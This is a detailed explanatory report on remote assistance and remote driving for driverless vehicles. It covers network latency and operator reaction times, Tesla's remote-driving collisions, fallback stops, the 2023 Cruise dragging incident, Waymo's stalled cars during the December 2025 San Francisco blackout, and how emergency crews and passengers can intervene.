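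Delay affects steering as well. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no change may turn it further, and then has to correct the excess when the video catches up. Delay also affects software that steers from video. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes a simulation in which a software controller replaced the driver and steered a car along its lane, with 30 runs at each of six latency settings. As the video delay increased, the car strayed further from its line and its corrections were increasingly mistimed. Delaying the commands as well made the car even less stable, and more runs ended early.

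A human driver can learn to allow for a steady delay, but has more trouble with one that keeps changing. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found this. Average latency is therefore an incomplete measure for remote driving, because it doesn't show how much the delay varies.

### The latencies that companies reported

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies in its inquiry for their average and worst-case latencies. It published these figures:

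| Company | Average, one-way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to staff in the US, 250 ms to staff overseas | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

The companies may not all have measured the same thing. Motional's figures differ by direction, which would make sense if they include video processing on the way to the operator and only a small command on the way back. A company that timed only the network would report a shorter delay, even if its operators experienced the same one. Worst-case figures are also hard to compare, because one company could report the slowest message ever recorded and another the slowest one in a thousand.

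Markey's office used Waymo's figures to challenge the company's argument that distance matters less than network quality. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, and their one-way latency is two-thirds higher than that of their American colleagues. If they were driving, the extra 100 ms in each direction would add nearly 3 m to a stop from 50 km/h, but they only advise the ADS, so the delay matters much less. The most serious gap in the table is Tesla's, because its staff may drive cars remotely.

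### How much delay can a remote driver handle?

Markey's office warned that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The warning is based on an early, often-cited experiment by Neumeier and colleagues from 2019. According to a summary by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, participants drove with latencies of 0, 150 and 300 ms in tasks that included parking, a double curve and a course of traffic cones. Their driving was not significantly worse at 150 ms than at 0 ms. At 300 ms, it was clearly worse in the harder tasks, especially among the cones, but often still acceptable in simple or slow ones.

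That result does not set a safety limit. Every real video link has some latency, so the figures presumably describe delay that the experimenters added to their equipment's existing latency. The office also compared 300 ms with companies' one-way figures, but delay in both directions affects a remote driver. Waymo's American connection takes 150 ms each way, so its round trip is already 300 ms.

A later experiment with a small mobile robot found a similar threshold. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), participants drove more slowly as the delay grew, and both their speed and their accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. They gave up speed to keep control, but still became less accurate beyond 300 ms. The reported statistics imply only ten participants, and driving a small robot differs from driving a car in traffic.

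Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 people in a driving simulator with a car seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. Each person made five drives past hazards such as a rolling box, pedestrians getting off a bus, roadworks and a faulty railway crossing. In four drives, the researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and used either a poor or a better video stream. The fifth had no added delay and the best picture. Without any added delay, the researchers measured 413 ms between a turn of the steering wheel and the resulting change on the screen, so the total delay in the other four drives was roughly 500 to 700 ms.

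Participants reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often with the longer delay, which suggests they were correcting more. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 ms added as with 100 ms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are compatible with anything from a somewhat lower crash rate to one about seven times as high. There were few crashes overall, about 0.28 per drive with 100 ms added and the poor picture, though that is frequent compared with real driving.

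Average speed changed little between the two delays. A company that monitored only speed could therefore miss a rise in crashes, although this experiment was too small to establish one. The researchers also report that delay raised participants' heart rates, and they propose using such signals to warn of overload. However, their table shows both heart rate and the interval between beats increasing, which is a reason for caution because the interval should shorten as heart rate rises.

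### The seconds before a person can act

These drivers were already at the controls. A remote operator who receives a sudden request first has to understand the scene, which can add far more delay than the network does.

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes how a Newcastle University team measured remote drivers' reactions using a 40-tonne electric truck that carried goods between a logistics site and Nissan's factory in north-east England. A safety driver rode on board. At some points the truck prompted the remote driver for a "go" or "no go" decision, and at others it stopped and the remote driver had to take over. The remote drivers watched the screens throughout in one condition and read from a tablet in the other.

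Those who were watching took an average of 2.9 seconds to move or speak, and 6.1 seconds to decide or start driving. Those who were reading took 8.2 and 10.3 seconds, partly because they had to put the tablet down. The gap between the first response and the decision was shorter after reading, at 2.1 seconds compared with 3.2. The readers may have assessed the scene before they moved, or they may have hurried. The team did not score whether the decisions were right.

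At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 85 m in 6.1 seconds and 144 m in 10.3 seconds. The 7 m it travels during the network delay is small by comparison. Better connections will not make a remote person quick enough to save a moving car from a hazard that has just appeared, so the ADS has to handle it.

Drivers on board also need time to take over from automation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of these takeovers, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which they took 2.72 seconds on average. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the driver, the traffic, the urgency and what the driver had been doing. Researchers also define takeover in different ways, so the difference between 2.72 and 6.1 seconds doesn't measure the delay caused by being remote.

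For a master's thesis supervised at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) put 47 people in a simulator and varied how much notice they had before driving remotely in city traffic. More notice helped, especially when the traffic was complex. Participants also did better when the video carried extra information from the vehicle's sensors. Early notice is hard for a robotaxi company to provide, though, because complex traffic is also where an ADS is least likely to predict several seconds ahead that it will need a person.

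### What a remote operator lacks

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver on board builds this up along the way. By the time they reach a blocked junction, they may have noticed a cyclist behind, heard a siren and passed a sign announcing the closure. A remote operator who answers a call sees only the junction. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that the accepted account of automated driving needs revising for people who are not in the vehicle they control. A short replay of the moments before the call would show the operator some of what they missed, but watching it takes time.

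A driver also senses the slope of the road and the speed of the vehicle through the body, as Linkov and Vanžura (2021) point out in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*. Someone in a fixed chair has to judge both from the screen, where a gentle slope is easy to miss. In earlier interviews cited by the Newcastle team, remote drivers asked for more motion feedback at their desks. But DLR's *Remote Driving* (2025) reports that scientists at DLR and Delft University of Technology found no measurable advantage from simulated motion in slow driving. Motion cues may matter more at higher speeds, where a driver can feel a tyre begin to slip.

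Depth is harder to replace. Most workstations show roughly what a driver would see, and on a flat screen this view distorts distances and angles and lets near objects hide far ones. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) compared it with views from above and behind the vehicle. Their 37 participants gave remote assistance at a busy simulated junction, in clear weather and in fog. The camera position affected how long participants took to decide, but the best position depended on the situation. For example, a view from above shows gaps accurately but makes objects harder to recognise. Drawing boxes around relevant road users, using data from the vehicle's other sensors, helped to make up for the fog, though this works only for objects that the sensors have detected.

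The audio that remote staff receive varies between companies. Zoox's letter to Markey mentions audio, so its staff may hear a siren before it appears on camera. Picture quality depends on the network, because a vehicle with little bandwidth must compress its video heavily. In a 2022 experiment cited by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the most heavily compressed pictures significantly lengthened people's reaction times, so a weak signal can delay the operator's response as well as the video.

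### Tesla's collisions under remote driving

By October 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five collisions in which a remote operator was controlling a Model Y robotaxi. The details below come from Tesla's filings, as reported in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) and, for the two August cases, in UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

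| Date and city | Speed | Object struck | What the operator was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph (13 km/h) | Metal fence | Moving a car that would not go forward; turned left and mounted the kerb |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph (14 km/h) | Construction barricade | Helping with navigation |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph (3 km/h) | Hidden tree stump | Getting out of a dead-end road, across a grassy slope |
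| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) | Parked SUV | Passing between the SUV and a concrete mixer |
| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) | Large rubbish container | Driving down an alley between the container and a utility pole |

In the four cases where the reports mention passengers, the cars were carrying none. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in the first two, a safety monitor was behind the wheel and had asked for the help. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* adds that the monitor in the fence collision had minor injuries. Tesla kept its written accounts of crashes confidential until May 2026. The Houston report was the first in which Tesla entered the driver type as remote. The critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) still counted five such cases on 24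 November.

Tesla does not mention latency as a cause in its accounts, and latency can explain very little in the slowest cases, because a car at 0.4 mph moves only 9 cm in half a second. An operator who hits a parked SUV at that speed has more likely misjudged the width of the gap or had no clear view of the car's corner. The stump was hidden, so a person in the driver's seat might have hit it too, although someone standing on the grass could have found it. At 8 or 9 mph, a car moves about 2 m in half a second, so delay could have contributed, but so could a steering mistake. The low speed limit kept the damage small in all five cases.

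Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often remote driving ends in a collision, because the company does not disclose how often its operators drive. Five collisions in 50 interventions would be alarming, while five in 50,000 might compare well with sending an employee to move the car. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but interventions that go well do not produce crash reports.

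The reports allow a rough comparison of collision rates. Remote operators were in control in five of the 36 robotaxi incidents that Tesla had reported by September, or about 14%. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort and limits its speed, so operators probably drive far less than 14% of the fleet's distance and have more collisions per mile than the fleet as a whole. This does not prove that they drive worse than the ADS would have in the same places, since they take over in narrow alleys and dead ends where the ADS is already stuck. A fair test would need the number of interventions, the distance driven in each, and the results when people on site moved cars out of similar spots.

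### Why remote assistance tolerates more delay

A remote driver has to keep correcting the car's path, so any delay in the video affects the next steering movement. Remote assistance usually requires only one answer from the human, and the driving that follows does not depend on the network. Hans and Walter therefore expect remote assistance to need less bandwidth and to work better where the network is weak. If a fallen tree has closed a road, for example, advice to turn round is as useful after ten seconds as after one.

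The video delay, the operator's thinking time and the reply delay must together be shorter than the time the operator's answer stays true, unless the ADS checks the answer again before it moves. A road closure may last all day, a traffic light a few seconds, and a gap in oncoming traffic only a second or two. If an operator approves a left turn using a picture that is three seconds old, a car approaching at 50 km/h is already 42 m closer than it looked. Reducing the latency from 250 to 150 ms each way would reduce that distance by less than 3 m.

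Schrank and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind, in which participants cleared a simulated vehicle to make a complex left turn. Fewer collisions occurred when boxes marked the relevant road users. Since there were collisions, the simulated vehicle could evidently act on a badly timed clearance. In a real robotaxi, the operator should be able to approve the turn in principle and let the ADS decide when to start, because it can measure the current gap.

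Markey's office found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous latency for remote assistance. A single limit would be hard to justify because it would have to cover both the fallen tree and the left turn. It also would not prevent errors that have little to do with delay. In the Austin school bus case, the stop arms were out throughout the exchange, so a 150 ms delay could not have made a correct answer wrong. A frozen picture, one many seconds old, or a careless look at a current one might have led to a wrong answer.

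Remote assistance also gives the operator time to think only because the vehicle has usually stopped. Hans and Walter note that a remote driver can, in principle, take over from an ADS while the vehicle is moving, if the request comes early enough. A remote assistant cannot drive, so an ADS that can no longer continue by itself must first stop the vehicle. Ten seconds of thought then only cause a delay in a car park, but in a live motorway lane the danger grows with every second the car stays there, because traffic keeps arriving from behind.

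## What does the vehicle do when no human can take over?

A driverless vehicle may have to stop itself if it loses contact with its remote operator or if nobody answers a question it sends. Engineers call this a minimal risk manoeuvre, or fallback manoeuvre, which takes the vehicle from normal travel to its minimal risk condition.

If a fallback manoeuvre goes badly in a vehicle with onboard controls, a test driver can take the wheel while the car is moving, or an employee can climb in after it has stopped and drive it away. A Cybercab or a Zoox vehicle has no steering wheel, so its fallback has to work without help and should end somewhere the vehicle can stay until help comes.

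The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line. A better one also steers to keep the car in its lane through bends. The most useful one moves the car to the shoulder or the kerb, but it needs working steering, a view of the traffic alongside and a free space to stop. The fault that triggers the manoeuvre may make this impossible. For example, a car that has lost its side sensors may have to stop in its lane because it cannot tell whether the next lane is empty.

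The effect of a lost connection depends on what the remote operator was doing. If the operator was giving advice, the automated driving system (ADS) is still driving and can continue or choose a place to stop. According to Motional's letter to Senator Markey, a robotaxi that loses its connection during an exchange moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Nuro told Markey that its vehicles automatically enter a safe state if they lose all connectivity. If the operator was steering, the vehicle no longer has a driver. Tesla listed the checks its cars make before remote driving begins, but did not explain what a car does if the connection fails during remote driving.

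### Remote operation only where the vehicle can stop unaided

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that remote operation is most dangerous in conditions that the ADS cannot handle, although companies often present it as a way to get through them. They would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and one of its four authors works for the remote-driving company Vay.

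The main example is a construction site outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The automated driving system (ADS) reaches the site and calls a remote operator, who guides the vehicle between the barriers. Halfway through, the connection fails, leaving the ADS without help at the site. It might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end collision. The ADS wasn't designed to stop safely there, so nobody can predict what it will do.

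Brettin and colleagues argue that designers cannot rely on the ADS as the backup for stopping somewhere like a construction site unless they have shown that it works in those conditions, in which case it hardly needs a remote operator to drive it through. This argument is a little too simple, because stopping is easier than driving through and an ADS might be good enough only to stop. The company would then have to demonstrate that ability separately, which is close to what the paper proposes.

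The proposal gives remote operation its own ODD, which covers the conditions in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection. A separate onboard system, built only for stopping, could make this ODD larger than that of the ADS. In a hypothetical example on a motorway with a limit of 80 km/h, the ADS can drive in dry weather, the stopping system also works in rain, and neither works in snow. A remote operator may take over in rain, because the vehicle can still stop properly if the link fails, but not in snow, however good the connection is.

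Other engineers have tried to make the connection more dependable, for instance by planning routes through areas with strong coverage. Brettin and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient. A manufacturer can duplicate a sensor or a computer inside the car, but it does not control the mobile network's masts or how many people use them. Using two modems on two networks reduces the risk but does not remove it. If the vehicle can stop well by itself, losing the connection is an inconvenience the designers have planned for.

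### Why the car can't simply brake

The paper distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk. A car stopped in a dark motorway lane may be in a minimal risk condition but far from a safe state. The paper also doesn't count a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings, even if the stop happens to end well.

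In an earlier study, Brettin and other colleagues simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They found a high probability of a rear-end collision, even when the car braked no harder than a human would, and judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and another car is following one second behind at the same speed. If both brake equally hard, the gap must be at least as long as the distance the following car covers before its driver reacts. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 m in that time, but the gap is only 14 m. If the vehicle braked half as hard, the following driver would have enough room, but the vehicle's braking distance would double from about 14 m to 28 m, which could be fatal for a road worker standing 20 m ahead. No fixed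 braking force suits both cases, so the vehicle has to detect what is ahead and behind before it selects one.

Another proposal, the "free corridor", requires the road ahead of a remotely driven vehicle to stay clear for its full braking distance. This protects the worker but not the car behind. The British Standards Institution's guide to remote operation, which Brettin and colleagues cite, therefore calls for some self-driving ability on board even in vehicles that people always drive remotely, so that the vehicles can stop safely when the link fails.

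The proposal's drawback is that remote operators could no longer rescue a vehicle from every situation. The stopping system would have to recognise barriers, workers and free space in places where the ADS had failed, and the paper acknowledges that it would amount to a level 4 system itself. Its task would be easier, since it would drive for only a few seconds while slowing down. The vehicle would also have to detect when it was leaving the permitted domain, but the paper offers no method for this. It also leaves open whether operators should be allowed to break the rule when someone is in immediate danger, or in natural disasters and war zones.

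Low speed makes the rule much easier to satisfy. A car travelling at Tesla's 10 mph limit stops almost as soon as its brakes engage, and a driver following it is also moving slowly. For the short recoveries that Tesla describes, braking on the spot may be an adequate fallback in most places, though not on a railway crossing.

### Stops that block the road

Even a gentle, well-controlled stop can harm people outside the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, in one case at a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran them, blamed mobile networks overloaded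 by a music festival across the city.

The survey draws on press reports, court papers and complaints by city agencies, so it shows what can happen but not how often. In each case the car reduced its own risk of a collision but created a different risk for drivers who had to swerve around it or for patients waiting for an ambulance. An ADS that measures only collision risk will count all these stops as successes.

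Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, has argued for years that the definition of minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard that a stop must meet. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* applies this to SAE's levels of automation. If a vehicle waiting for remote help keeps moving safely or reaches a true minimal risk condition, he would class it as level 4. If it merely pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, because the vehicle is in effect relying on a person to finish the job.

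### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Pulling over can do more harm than staying put, as happened with a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing near Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it.

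California's Department of Motor Vehicles described this second movement in its order of 24 October 2023 suspending Cruise's driverless permits. The car travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before its final stop. The woman survived with serious injuries.

The best technical account comes from the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis accompanied a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024) to the boards of Cruise and General Motors. Cruise had commissioned both, but they were critical of the company and its car. The ADS wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and responded as its designers intended for that type of crash. Clearing the lane is usually sensible after a minor sideswipe. The ADS had also lost track of the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car came to rest, but the ADS did not classify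 or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

Remote staff had no real chance to prevent the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel's timeline, the car contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre within the same minute and sent a three-second video. A 14-second video, which ended before the pull-over, followed about three minutes later. If the car averaged half its top speed, the whole movement took about four seconds, less time than the Newcastle truck drivers needed to reach a decision even when they were already watching their screens. Remote staff could have protected the woman only if the car had been required to wait for them before it moved again.

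Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision of this kind. But a car that never moves after a crash will sometimes block an ambulance or stand in fast traffic. A possible compromise is to do what a Waymo car did after it struck a child in Santa Monica, which was to stay in its lane until a remote agent directed it to the kerb. This gives someone time to check for a person under the car, but it works only while the car has a connection and an agent is free to look.

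### A fallback that needed a running engine

Aviation had faced the same kind of problem years earlier. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, a large surveillance aircraft with no pilot aboard, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. No one was injured. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to problems in the ground control room.

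The pilot's console locked up during the flight, so the pilot switched control to the neighbouring console, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. A lever on that console adjusted the camera's iris. After the switch, the same lever controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the cut-off position. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching, but the pilot did not, and the engine stopped.

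The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. If the aircraft lost its connection, it was programmed to climb to a set altitude and fly a planned course until someone regained contact. Hoping to trigger this response, the pilot shut down the ground control equipment. Without engine power, the aircraft could not climb. It kept descending, passed below the ground antenna's line of sight and crashed. The NTSB named the missed checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control room as the probable cause.

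The designers of the lost-link procedure had assumed that the aircraft would be working normally except for the loss of contact with the ground. In Nogales, the fault that led to the loss of contact had already disabled what the fallback needed. A road vehicle can usually stop where it is, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. But a pull-over that depends on steering, power or a clear view can fail in the same way, so engineers need to test it with those already unavailable.

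### The San Francisco blackout

The link between Waymo's cars and its remote staff seems to have held throughout 20 December 2025, but Waymo ran out of people to answer the cars. A substation fire that Saturday cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Smart Cities Dive, citing the utility PG&E, reported that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected.

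Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its driverless service, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and responses were delayed.

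Waymo's filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, says that a car that had sent a request about a dark traffic signal waited until an agent replied. The next month, Waymo told Markey that its ADS resolves most requests by itself. That may be true overall, but at a dark signal the car could need the agent's answer before it moved.

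According to the timeline in the same filing, Waymo detected some dark signals as early as noon but noticed no particular difficulty for several hours. At about 3 pm it began to bring some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park its cars or return them to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

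Suspending rides did not clear the streets at once because cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark junctions. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes its count is too low because its staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping.

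An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car on its route and arrived 40 minutes late. The outage also overloaded the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. City dispatchers trying to report problems with the cars called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road.

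### How many cars stopped, and for how long?

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to disclose the number of stalled cars, treating it as confidential. The company disclosed it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area, and the company logged 1,593 stops there of at least two minutes. Later news reports gave this figure as almost 1,600 stops.

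The state counts a stop when a car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was necessary. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as a traffic jam or another driver's erratic behaviour. The figure also counts stops rather than cars, and each car made about two on average. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. That cannot be right if only 829 robotaxis were in the area.

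Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and that its staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. The city estimated up to 64 retrievals by taking 4% of the 1,593 stops. The SFCTA's summary gives at least 63, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports more than 60. All three figures seem to come from Waymo's data, so they are probably not independent. They also include cars that had parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cases in which police or fire crews moved a car, while the city's records show at least four.

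The count of stops doesn't show how long each one lasted, so a two-minute nuisance at a dark junction counts the same as a forty-minute stop that can block a street through the worst of an emergency. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet.

### Seventy operators and three thousand cars

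Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) partly answers the second question, though in a different setting. It reports roughly 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars send requests and how long each one takes, and Waymo has published neither figure. Invented figures can still show how such a system behaves.

Suppose that each request occupies an operator for 30 seconds. One operator can then answer 120 an hour, and 70 can answer 8,400, or 140 a minute. The number of operators a fleet needs is:

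operators needed = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, the fleet needs 25 operators, so 70 seem more than enough. If each car sends six an hour, the fleet needs 150. Requests then arrive at 300 a minute, the 70 operators answer 140, and the backlog grows by 160 a minute.

A waiting car sends no further requests, so the backlog levels off when so many cars have stopped that those still driving send only 140 requests a minute.

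| Requests per driving car per hour | Operators needed | Backlog growth at the start, per minute | Cars stopped once the backlog levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | None | About 25 |
| 2 | 50 | None | About 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 900 |
| 6 | 150 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 250 | 360 | 2,160 |

Up to nearly three requests an hour, the system copes and its managers see quick answers. Soon after that it can't keep up. At six requests an hour, more than half the fleet is standing still, and each car waits about 11 minutes for 30 seconds of attention.

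On an ordinary day, a company can safely plan around the average number of busy operators because the cars need help for unrelated reasons. One car may be stuck behind a badly parked van while another is held up by a road closure across town, and some cars need help when others don't. If 25 operators are busy on average, chance alone would usually move the number up or down by about five, so 70 operators would almost always be enough.

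That calculation assumes that the cars need help independently of one another. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour, so their requests rise together instead of averaging out. The company could not predict this surge from years of ordinary records, because they cover days when the cars' problems were independent. A flood, a big street festival or a software fault in every car could have the same effect. Extra staff would help only if they were already on duty, and even doubling the 70 operators to 140 would leave the example fleet ten short.

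The cars can also make the surge worse. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may send its own request, adding to the queue that is holding up the car in front. Operators who answer requests strictly in order of arrival may spend their time on cars that have nowhere to go, when answering the car at the front of the line first could free the whole street. Smith says he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and that they can cause longer delays than the staff shortage would by itself.

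He was speculating, but a rough calculation suggests he may have a point. If each of the 7,000 dark signals had prompted one 30-second request, the day's requests would have taken about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could have done in under an hour. Something else must therefore have contributed. Agents may have needed much longer than 30 seconds to judge a chaotic junction, fewer of them may have been on duty or certified for the task, or cars may have sent several requests at the same signal. Cars caught in traffic jams would also have added requests. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing the number of requests and the waiting times for that evening.

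According to Fortune, Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That fits the timeline, since the lights had been out for hours before Waymo suspended its service. But engineers had written the rule that made a car wait at a dark junction until it got an answer, and that rule suited a smaller fleet. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, calls for regulation of remote assistance.

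### Fewer questions in a blackout

Waymo's main remedy is to stop its cars from requesting remote help during power cuts. Its staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there handle dark signals more confidently. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told the hearing that in such an outage they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, which should let it react sooner than it did in December. It told the supervisors that it had given its emergency line staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

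In the queue example, this lowers the number of requests per car, which works faster than hiring. It also removes a second opinion at junctions where other drivers may be confused or impatient. That trade-off seems reasonable at a dark junction, because the main danger is crossing traffic, which the car's own sensors can detect, and human drivers manage with the same rule. It would be a bad trade-off when the car has detected what might be a school bus, because a school bus's stop signal applies even when the road is clear.

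The remedy works only if Waymo notices the outage and can still communicate with the cars. An earthquake could knock out the traffic signals and the mobile network together, so that neither the regional message nor any agent's answer would reach the cars. Smith and a fellow legal scholar, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and recovery crews, and roads blocked by the vehicles themselves. San Francisco's agencies want the state to require such plans, scaled to fleet size, and exercises to test them.

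A car could do more on its own while it waits for a human to respond. After meeting several dark signals in a row, it could infer that there is a power cut. If no answer arrives within, say, a minute, and the way is clear, it could leave the junction and park at the kerb, where waiting another half hour does much less harm. Aurora describes a similar rule for its trucks on motorways. A city street offers fewer places to pull in, so a robotaxi would do better to look for one before it enters a junction it may not be able to leave.

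## What can passengers, police and firefighters still do?

People at the scene often reach a stuck robotaxi before the company's crew does. They can open a door, block the car's path, cut its power or push it. For almost anything else they need the company's help.

### Getting out

The door is the only part of a driverless car that a passenger can operate directly. Buttons that end the trip or call support only send a request, which the automated driving system (ADS) or a remote operator carries out. A mechanical door release moves the latch itself, so it works without electricity or a phone signal.

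The Cybercab's door handle works in two stages. When there is power, lifting it opens the door electrically, as does a button on the touchscreen. Lifting it all the way releases the latch mechanically, according to Tesla's guide for emergency crews. If the low-voltage battery fails, the doors, windows and screen lose power, and only the mechanical release works. The passenger then has to push a heavy door outwards and upwards and hold it there, which an injured person might not manage alone. If the window is closed, it may crack or shatter.

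Tesla also designed the car to park when a passenger unbuckles a seat belt. Tesla lists this as a way for emergency crews to keep a car still but does not explain what happens if someone unbuckles at speed.

Zoox passengers normally open the doors from a touchscreen or have a remote operator do it, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025). Each side of the cabin also has an emergency release handle, which the passenger pulls up 90 degrees. If the vehicle has power, the doors then open by themselves. Otherwise, someone must hold the handle up while pulling the right-hand door open. After a crash, a red light flashes beside the handle, and the powered doors work for about five minutes before the 12-volt batteries run down. If the vehicle loses its connection, the remote operator can no longer help with the doors. Zoox designed the vehicle to pull over in that case, according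 to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*.

Waymo's Jaguar has a full set of driver's controls, but the gear selector, parking brake and start-stop button do not respond while the ADS is driving, according to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025). Buttons on the steering wheel start a call with Waymo's staff if the car has a working connection. The car will not drive itself while any door is open.

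None of this helps much when the car is moving fast. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis After Fleet Blows Through Freeway Construction Zones* describes the ride of Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through cones into a closed work area on Highway 101 near San Francisco. He shouted "Stop, Waymo" to no effect, and the car eventually left the freeway by itself. The site is not a strong source, but it is plausible that he was stuck, since opening a door on a freeway would have been more dangerous than staying inside.

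### Taking over a car with a steering wheel

Police or firefighters who need to move a Waymo Jaguar first open a door to keep it from driving off and chock the wheels in case it rolls. If the doors are locked, Waymo can unlock them remotely, or the crew can break a window when there is no time to wait. They should keep one door open until they have switched the car off or cut its 12-volt supply.

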